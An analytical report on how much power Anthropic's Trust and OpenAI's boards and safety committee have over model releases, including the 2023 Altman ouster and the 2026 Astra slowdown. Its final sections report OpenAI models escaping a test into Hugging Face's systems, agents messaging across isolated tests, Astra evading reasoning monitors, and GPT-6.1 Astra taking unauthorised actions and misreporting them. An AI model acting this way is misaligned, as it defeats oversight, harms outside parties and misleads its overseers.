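The Trust's board majority is only four seats to three, and for part of 2026 a vacancy left it without a majority in practice. The LessWrong user loops (2026) worked out who held each seat on 7 October in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Investors with voting preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The Trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

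That left three directors on each side, and under the charter at the time the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split over a release that summer between the Trust's directors and the others, the chief executive could have cast the deciding vote on his own disputed decision. The trustees could have fixed this at any time by filling the seat, so the vacancy is better evidence of how urgently they regarded their majority than of how well the Trust was designed.

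Zinner adds that filling one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval. If someone else can refuse the Trust's candidate, the trustees can freely fill only three seats, one short of a majority.

### Share classes and the November listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. For the listing, the company divided its common stock into five classes, only one of which the public could buy.

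| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total while Class F exists | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
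| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | One share, held by the Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general vote | No |

The general vote covers most stockholder decisions, including the three board seats that the Trust does not fill. The founders win every such vote if they agree. If a majority of them cannot agree, their share follows the split among Class A voters, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Class T has no expiry date, but Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days.

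The listing kept the Trust's four board seats unchanged but gave the founders more power. Preferred stockholders used to have their own director, but the founders' votes now decide all three remaining seats. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, have no general vote, and Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote.

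The Trust's role in electing the board protects a cautious decision from investors who would rather have the revenue, but it doesn't reduce Anthropic's financial commitments. The company had contracts worth roughly $900bn, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7bn due in the twelve months from the end of September. It expected to keep about $117bn from the share sales, so it could probably pay for a pause of some months. It might not be able to pay for a pause of several years, whoever elected the board.

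*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL, describes a plan to divide the board into three groups serving three-year terms once the founders have gone, an arrangement companies once used against hostile takeovers. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that. The Trust may therefore matter more as a successor to the founders than as a check on them. That is a reasonable role for a trust, but it does little to check release decisions in the near term.

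### From electing directors to stopping a release

In its S-1, Anthropic says that trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or the setting of strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If the trustees learned that the chief executive was about to release a model they considered too dangerous, they could advise him against it. If he went ahead, they could take the matter to the four directors they elected, who would all have to vote together to outvote the other three. The board would then have to instruct the chief executive to stop, or dismiss him. If the directors refused to act, the trustees could remove them and elect others.

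Every step after the first takes time, while a company can release a model in a day. The directors also make their own judgments, so Hastings or Narasimhan might listen to the trustees and decide that the chief executive was right. The Trust could then prevail only by replacing them with directors who had in effect promised their votes in advance.

The board's safety and risk committee had two members in October, Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the Trust. The committee is probably the trustees' most direct influence over a particular model. But under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the directors and trustees normally hear about a Risk Report only after management has approved it.

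In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trustees regular briefings, the right to request an external review of a Risk Report, and the right to approve the reviewers. A trustee with no background in machine learning can now get an expert's second opinion, and management cannot pick a lenient reviewer without the Trust's agreement. But requesting a review does not delay a release, and the policy requires the trustees' consent only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the danger from rivals' models. The board can amend the policy after consulting the Trust, so these rights are less secure than the right to elect directors, which is in the charter.

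Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, gives the Trust more power than this. It describes an opaque trust that can block important decisions under terms Anthropic has not disclosed. The difference may be partly one of wording. By loops's reading of the charter, Anthropic had to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a change in ownership of most of the shares, presumably so that the trustees could get their directors to stop them. A newspaper could fairly call that blocking. The unpublished agreements might also contain a true veto. Even so, a right to stop Anthropic from handing a model to another company would not let the Trust stop it from selling access to customers.

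### Who can overrule or dissolve the Trust

The designers deliberately let a supermajority of stockholders amend the Trust and its powers, which Morley and colleagues described as "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". A failsafe is useful because the trustees choose their own successors, have no money at risk and answer to no electorate. Without one, the company would be stuck with trustees who became incompetent or fell under somebody's influence, and investors might have refused to put money into it.

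Sceptics concluded soon afterwards that the Trust might be powerless, because Anthropic had never shown that the trustees could do anything the stockholders disliked. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority needed to overrule the trustees, so outsiders could not tell whether it would take nearly every stockholder or just a few large ones. Morley and colleagues also wrote that the trust agreement could be enforced by the company itself and by groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough, which sounded odd for a body meant to restrain the company.

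Longterm Wiki traces the 85% figure that later circulated to an earlier version of the charter, which offered two routes to changing the Trust from November 2025. One involved 75% of the voting common stock held by the founders, and the other required 85% of the voting power. The site relied on an AI model to check the figure against the charter, and in any case the figure should not be quoted as the current rule. In the charter as amended in September 2026, loops found no clause that would let other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes. From this, loops inferred that any mechanism for dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement, and that some large majority of stockholders could presumably still use it.

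Anthropic then replaced that charter too, for the listing. Mowshowitz read the S-1 and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The cover page is consistent with this, because it gives employees Class E shares that vote only on certain matters, but it does not list those matters or state the majority required. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters story, described the employees' shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. The founders' 50.1% does not by itself let them elect or remove the Trust's directors, so they would need further consent, plausibly from the employees. Mowshowitz's conclusion is therefore likely, though the exact vote required remains unclear.

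The old 85% threshold would also give the Trust less protection under the new share structure. If it still applied to the general vote, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 percentage points out of the 49.9 that belong to Class A, or about 70% of the Class A votes, some of which they already hold. The threshold would protect the Trust mainly against the founders acting alone, whereas under the earlier structure it protected the Trust against almost any group of stockholders.

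### The Trust's reported part in the Mythos rollout

There is one public report that the trustees influenced a release. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations. Trustees encouraged that limited rollout, according to one unnamed source in a Financial Times report summarised by the data company Dealroom.

A single source of this kind can make it believable that the trustees discussed the release and favoured caution, but it is much weaker evidence that they changed the decision. Anthropic's managers had their own reasons to restrict a model that could help people break into computer systems, so the trustees may only have encouraged what the managers already intended to do. Before crediting the Trust with the decision, one would want to know what the company had planned before the trustees spoke, ideally from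 a document or a second person who was present. The source's position also matters, because both the trustees and the company look better if the Trust appears to be working.

Even if the report is right, the trustees gave advice rather than using their formal power. Advice can work well when management is undecided, and it may carry more weight when it comes from people who elect the board. But the Mythos case does not show what would happen if the chief executive disagreed.

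Anthropic's removal of the pause rule two months earlier is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. The Trust existed throughout the long effort to rewrite the policy, and Anthropic still dropped its promise to stop. The trustees may have found Karnofsky's arguments convincing, in which case they did their job and reached a conclusion that the rule's supporters disliked. Or they may have objected and lost. Outsiders cannot tell which happened because the trustees do not publish their advice.

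### What overriding the Trust would cost

The consequences of overriding the Trust depend on which of its powers is involved. Management can ignore a trustee's advice with very little consequence unless the trustees are willing to complain in public or replace directors. Going ahead before the board can meet loses management some goodwill. Abolishing the Trust would have far more serious consequences, because Anthropic has described it to its investors, its employees and the public as a central part of the company, and would have to explain in securities filings why it no longer wanted it.

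If Mowshowitz is right, much of that cost is persuading the employees. They might well refuse, since many people join Anthropic because of its stated mission. But employees who own stock gain from a profitable release, and their gain increases with the company's value. Their veto is therefore least reliable when the most money is at stake, the same weakness that a fixed override cost had in the invented example. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which reduces the temptation of money but not the belief that Anthropic has to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

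The relocation objection applies here with some force. The people most likely to want to override the Trust are the managers whose decisions it is supposed to check, and several of them are founders. Before the listing, the main worry was that outside investors would combine to remove the trustees. The new share structure largely prevents this, because the biggest outside investors, Amazon and Google, hold shares without votes. But it gives Dario Amodei and the other founders a majority of the general vote, so the Trust is less well protected against them than against outside investors.

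An owner can also leave a mission's guardians in place and act against someone else, such as the chief executive. Fortune (2026) described a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, and counted only three for-profit companies that have installed mission guardians who could override investors. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's has accused its parent company, Unilever, of dismissing the Ben & Jerry's chief executive for supporting the brand's political activism. If the accusation is true, Unilever acted against the mission by removing the manager who was carrying it out.

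Anthropic's trustees have indirect power over the chief executive, because they elect most of the board, and a company's board ordinarily hires and fires the chief executive. Dismissal is the one threat that management could not ignore. But the trustees would have to believe that staff and investors would accept it. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023, and four days later he was back and most of them were leaving the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*).

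## OpenAI's boards before 2024

The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 had the authority to do so, but he was reinstated within five days. About a year earlier, a separate body that OpenAI shared with Microsoft had failed less publicly, when Microsoft gave users in India access to a new model without the body's approval. Both episodes came up in 2026 at the trial of Musk v. Altman, in which Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Several of the people involved testified under oath, though often in answer to lawyers who wanted to make OpenAI look bad.

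### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds products on its models. In a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board whose processes the two companies had set up in 2021, well before any law required one. A model that reached a capability threshold agreed by the companies needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which would include use in a product such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

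Staff prepared a file for each review, recording how they had looked for, measured and dealt with risks. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the finished product. Microsoft's statement, dated 26 October 2023, listed GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, among those that had been through the joint process.

The safety board's design was sensible on paper, since it covered both companies and reviewed models before release. But it reviewed a model only if somebody submitted it, and Microsoft described no penalty for failing to do so. The reviews may also have been fairly crude. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, compared building AI models to alchemy in her testimony and said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto, 2026).

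### The India test

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the safety board had evaluated it (*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, had made the same allegation to the New York Times two years earlier, in a June 2024 article republished by the NZ Herald.

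The New Yorker published a longer investigation in April 2026, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises its findings. Together these accounts show roughly who knew about the test.

| Who | What they knew, and when | Where the account comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Ran the test in 2022, after OpenAI had reportedly advised against it | The New Yorker, as summarised by Madhyamam |
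| The Deployment Safety Board | Found out during the test, from reports that Bing was acting strangely | Kokotajlo, who heard it from others, in the NZ Herald |
| Altman | Did not mention the test at a meeting of OpenAI's directors; may or may not have known of it by then | The New Yorker, as summarised by Madhyamam |
| Tasha McCauley, a director | Heard about it informally after that meeting | The New Yorker, as summarised by Madhyamam |

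Microsoft's account has changed. In February 2023 it told reporters that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 using "earlier models", a statement quoted in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*. That statement could be true of the older tests but omit a later one with GPT-4. In 2024, Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft confirmed after the New Yorker article appeared that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The confirmation goes against the company's interest and agrees with Campbell's sworn testimony, so it is much more believable than the denial.

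Shaw also said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology, in early 2023. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statement that the joint board's processes dated from 2021 and that GPT-4 had been through them. Perhaps the companies renamed or reorganised the board in between. If so, Microsoft may have bypassed a less formal process in 2022 than the one it described to the British government a year later.

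OpenAI's role is less clear. The New Yorker, as summarised, found that OpenAI advised against the test and that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about it. These findings can both be true if the advice came from people below the leadership, or if Microsoft heard the objection and went ahead without saying so. Whether Altman's silence at the meeting was a serious failing depends on whether he knew about the test by then. *Sam Altman’s ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* mentions a denial by OpenAI's lead counsel, but it is unclear which part of the story the lawyer denied. When Kokotajlo went public, OpenAI replied only in general terms, saying it was proud of its safety record.

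Kokotajlo said that once the safety board learned of the test, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored". If they are right, Microsoft faced no consequences for bypassing the board.

Campbell objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", though she did not think that this particular model posed a huge risk. The safety board had not yet evaluated GPT-4 when Microsoft began the test. Even if people would take more care with a model that frightened them, Microsoft was relying on a judgement that little was at stake, which the board existed to check. Waiting for a review would also have been easier then than for a later model with hundreds of millions of users.

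The test could also have been useful to reviewers, because users in India seem to have encountered a misbehaving Bing chatbot months before the public launch, according to Fortune (2023), although Fortune did not identify the model behind it. In February 2023 the launched version told a New York Times columnist that it was in love with him. OpenAI, which had built the model, had warned Microsoft that it might take time to reduce such strange answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. Microsoft launched against this advice, and by Microsoft's own account a reviewer had approved the launch.

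### GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023, another OpenAI model nearly went without review by the safety board. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board. TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* reports that she then contacted Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and made sure the model went through review anyway.

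Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued at trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, without any safety review. The evidence for that is weak. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director at the time, had included the dispute in a memo to other directors. But he told OpenAI's lawyer under oath that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He had not spoken to Kwon and had relied for the story on Murati, who is the better witness because she was part of the conversation.

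If her account is accurate, the board reviewed the model only because Murati checked what Altman had told her. A rule that engineers could not switch on a model for customers without the board's recorded approval would have worked even if she had not checked.

### Five days in November

OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, and investors had no vote on its board. McCauley testified that she had joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about this structure, because it seemed able to resist pressure from investors, but it depended on the company's leaders keeping the directors informed. The news site Piedmont Exedra reports that by 2023 the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. McCauley said they were also concerned about his resistance to oversight.

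The board then had six members: Altman, company president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, and the independent directors McCauley, Toner and Adam D'Angelo. In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that for at least a year he had considered proposing Altman's removal. He had been waiting until the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left. At the independent directors' request, he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. He kept it from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

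Board members could also come under pressure to leave. In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether to ask her to leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. A month later, he and Toner both voted to remove Altman as chief executive.

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026) lists some of the concerns that later emerged, including his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund and inaccurate information he had given the board about the company's safety processes. Murati became interim chief executive, and Emmett Shear soon replaced her.

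The company's executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting it be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed it. He opposed it and the other directors were more receptive, but the talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

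Then 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors stepped down and reinstated Altman. (*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* gives the number of signatories as over 750.) Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire all of them. Murati had helped supply the evidence against Altman, but she too backed his return because she believed the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

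Altman returned on 22 November. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

### Whether the board could have stopped a release

When the directors dismissed Altman, they did not withhold a model, order a pause or cite a dangerous test result. The episode therefore cannot show how OpenAI's staff or Microsoft would have reacted to a refusal to release a particular model.

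Altman's dismissal in November 2023 is still relevant because a board relies on the threat of dismissal to enforce its other instructions. If the directors had refused to approve GPT-4 Turbo and Altman had released it anyway, their main remedy would have been to dismiss him, and that remedy failed when they used it. A chief executive who has survived one dismissal has less reason to fear another. Directors are also more reluctant to attempt one if they have seen colleagues lose their seats over it.

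The board might have been able to sustain a narrower decision, though, such as delaying one product by a few weeks, because employees would probably not resign over that. Some who signed the letter might also have sided with the board if it had shown them evidence that a model was dangerous, but in 2023 it gave them a brief complaint about candour that they could not check. A year's delay would be harder to defend because it would threaten the value of employees' shares and of Microsoft's investment, which had grown by $10bn in 2023.

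The board also handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. Before the dismissal, it had not occurred to him to speak to several people whose experiences he described in his memo, and he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. This was a serious mistake, because the staff's reaction decided the outcome. A better-prepared board might have lined up support among senior staff and a successor they would accept. It is therefore hard to say how much of the failure was due to the board's weak position and how much to its poor preparation.

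The letter may overstate how many employees were ready to leave. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on one of OpenAI's safety teams, refused to sign and later described pressure to do so. He agreed that the directors should resign, but objected that the letter did not demand an independent board to replace them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, argued that many people may have signed to protect themselves, so nobody knows how many believed what they signed. The directors gave in before anyone had to carry out the threat, so they never learned how many employees would have left.

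Microsoft's offer made the threat far more credible. Employees could leave without losing their income or colleagues and continue much the same work at a company where OpenAI's directors had no authority. The directors could have refused to resign and kept formal control of a nearly empty organisation. Toner's reply to the executives had some logic, since a nonprofit can serve its mission by closing a dangerous project. But if most of OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, the project would have continued there even after OpenAI closed.

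The India test exposed a different weakness. The Deployment Safety Board would have been stronger if a contract had barred Microsoft from offering a model to any user, even in a trial, before the board approved it. That would have done little for OpenAI's directors, who had already used their formal authority and needed enough real authority to keep the company running afterwards. A contract that stopped Microsoft from hiring the staff in bulk might have helped them, although employees could still have gone elsewhere.

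The reversal also changed who would supervise OpenAI's later releases. Campbell testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced. In May 2024, with Altman still in charge, OpenAI announced a new safety and security committee.

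## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024. It could only make recommendations, and Altman was a member. Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety and security practices. In September, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it became an independent committee of the board. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who had kept his board seat through the 2023 crisis; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

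The committee, together with the full board, could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Company leaders would brief it on the safety tests for major models, and it would have regular contact with the safety and security teams. Anthropic's trustees have no such direct power over a release. But the board had created the committee and so could presumably have weakened or dissolved it.

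### The agreements with Delaware and California

The attorneys general of Delaware and California made the committee much harder to remove. In late 2024, OpenAI proposed separating the nonprofit from the business it controlled, leaving the nonprofit to do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had already opened a review. Delaware law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She and California's Rob Bonta pressed the company to keep the nonprofit in charge, and in October 2025 they allowed a revised plan to proceed with conditions. OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit appoints its directors.

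The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main conditions. The committee must stay with the nonprofit. It oversees safety and security in model development and deployment, and it can demand further safeguards or halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Its chair may not sit on the corporation's board but may attend all board meetings and must receive the safety information that the directors receive. When the corporation's directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

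OpenAI's published thresholds cover only a few dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. The clause about thresholds lets the committee stop a model that falls below them if the tests were poor, the model deceives its users, or it poses a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Without the clause, managers could answer any objection by showing that the model fell below the thresholds.

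Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). The California agreement supports his account, since it requires the committee's powers to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". That passage is quoted in *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a loss for the public. The agreements therefore mainly changed how difficult it is to override the committee.

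### What it would cost to overrule the committee

OpenAI can no longer abolish the committee or ignore its orders without risking legal action by two states. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the corporation's mission or a reduction in its own special voting rights. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general's staff at least once a quarter, and some of the nonprofit's directors twice a year. In principle, the attorneys general could also act against the committee if it allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, because its members owe legal duties to the nonprofit's mission.

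This is a stronger protection than Anthropic's Trust appears to have, but somebody has to enforce it, as with McCallum's central bank contracts. It depends on whether two state officials would sue one of the country's most valuable companies over a model they may know little about, possibly after its release. Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", but so far neither state has had to show whether it would sue.

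Investors can put limited pressure on the directors. Shareholders can remove the corporation's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares after the restructuring, so if votes followed shareholdings, removing a director without its support would have required about nine tenths of the remaining votes. Such a vote would not remove anyone from the committee, because its members serve on it as directors of the nonprofit, but three of the four also sit on the corporation's board and could lose those seats.

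### From staff tests to the committee

Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests on the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a team of safety leaders from across the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety framework, the group decides whether the model has crossed the "High" or "Critical" threshold in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a "Critical" one creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. If the group is unsure, it can ask for a longer study, such as laboratory trials or an outside assessment.

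For a model above a threshold, staff write a second report on safeguards. It describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the risk that remains. The group can then ask for more testing or recommend release, a more limited release, or further safeguards. It aims to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on all of them.

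The Safety Advisory Group has no veto over management, but the board's committee does. The committee can use its veto only when management wants to release a model, because there is nothing to overrule if management has already held the model back.

The committee also depends on what the company tells it. Staff choose the tests, the Safety Advisory Group interprets the results, and company leaders brief the committee. The committee's separate contact with the safety teams is valuable because a worried researcher might tell Kolter something a manager would leave out.

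OpenAI requires safeguards for models rated High before release, and for models rated Critical during development as well, so the framework governs pause decisions as well as release decisions. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

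As of September 2026, OpenAI had last revised the framework in April 2025, six months before the agreements. Not For Private Gain (2026) criticized the framework because it still did not account for the committee's power to halt a release. In May 2026, when OpenAI published a narrower framework for legal compliance, it called the existing one the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

### Two formal requests for delay

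When the Associated Press asked Kolter in late 2025 whether the committee had ever held up a model, he declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential. He answered on 12 May 2026, testifying under oath in Musk v. Altman. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," he said. He added that the committee had asked for information or data many other times before its final review, and that gathering it had delayed the model. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter also testified that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

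Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee has delayed some of OpenAI's model releases. He has an interest in appearing effective, but he was speaking under oath about events that his colleagues could contradict. The delays caused by requests for data may be as important as the formal ones. They suggest that OpenAI has to satisfy the committee in a final review before it can release a model, which gives the committee some leverage even if it cannot run its own tests.

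The absence of pushback is harder to interpret. Managers might have accepted the delays because they respected the committee's authority, or because the delays were short and had little effect on the business. As in the invented example, a refusal that has little effect on the business is likely to stand. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, what worried the committee, or what the company changed before releasing them. A week's delay to a minor model would be weak evidence of how managers would react if the committee held back the company's best model for six months.

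The limits of the committee's power are also partly secret. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or the September 2024 document in which the nonprofit's board defined its scope. The company has not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If managers can decide that a matter falls outside the definition, they can prevent the committee from vetoing it.

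### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face intrusion

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test of their hacking ability and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee the investigation and was receiving regular briefings on the new security controls and their effects. A week later, OpenAI added that it would take its completed review to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

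All of those briefings came after the intrusion. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI had noticed in May that AI agents in supposedly separate tests were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about this or about other early containment failures. The committee may have known and thought the response adequate, which would reflect badly on its judgement, or it may have learned about the problem when the public did, which would suggest that it had poor access to information.

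Part of the explanation may be that the committee reviews models at the end of the release process. One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would not have come before the committee for a launch review. The committee's formal remit includes model development, and the framework covers major agents that OpenAI uses only internally, but a general duty to oversee development is easier to neglect than a review that must happen before a launch. The committee would have had a comparable role here if staff had needed its approval to test a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards turned off.

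### The August slowdown

After the intrusion, OpenAI made a series of decisions to pause, resume and release, most of them concerning a new model called Astra.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the July intrusion | Pause some training of the latest models for two weeks | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
| 7 August | Pause internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | It could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability was Critical |
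| 28 August | Restart a large training run that it had kept on hold for longer | The new safety and security requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Rate Astra Critical and judge it fit for release | New safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk |
| 3 September | Release GPT-6 Astra | Same as above |
| Week before 28 September | Pause training of its most advanced models | Agents had exceeded their instructions |
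| 28 September | Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not meet the company's safety standard |

A model's hacking ability is Critical if, for example, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it announced the pause the next day. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, thought this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own model could do.

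OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the slowdown brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its expanded monitoring required extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work used. Some safety research was also delayed, although OpenAI moved it to the new secure systems first.

OpenAI described these decisions as its own and did not mention the committee in any of its four announcements about Astra between 7 August and 3 September. Under the framework, management was responsible for the decisions, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The committee was receiving briefings on the new controls at the time and may have pressed for some of those controls. It presumably reviewed Astra before the launch, if the practice Kolter described in May still held. But nothing OpenAI has published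 shows that the committee ordered the slowdown or set conditions for ending it.

The framework itself deserves some of the credit, since it requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. But OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and it did not do so in time. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising Astra's protections when it needed them. The group also reads the framework as requiring OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model further, whereas the company continued the work that met its new security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI promised to revise the framework. In 2024 it had said the committee would approve its framework for launches, so the committee shares responsibility for the missing standards.

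### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after the 7 August warning. It went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying users and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities at first.

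The test results in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) suggest that the company used the extra weeks well. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from some of the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face intrusion, and placed tempting targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into those targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

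But Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had more control over this reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI argued that Astra was better behaved overall and that the company had found these weaknesses mainly by asking the model to misbehave.

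That argument may be right, but accepting it means relying more on the model's good behaviour just as bad behaviour is becoming harder to detect. The committee could have halted the release on this ground alone, even if Astra met all the framework's requirements. If it considered doing so, its reasons for allowing the release would be among the most useful things OpenAI could publish about Astra.

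### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would hold back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised concerns, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). GPT-6.1 was more persistent than its predecessor but also more likely to take unauthorised actions. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, cited reports that it was also more deceptive and failed to tell people about actions it had or had not taken.

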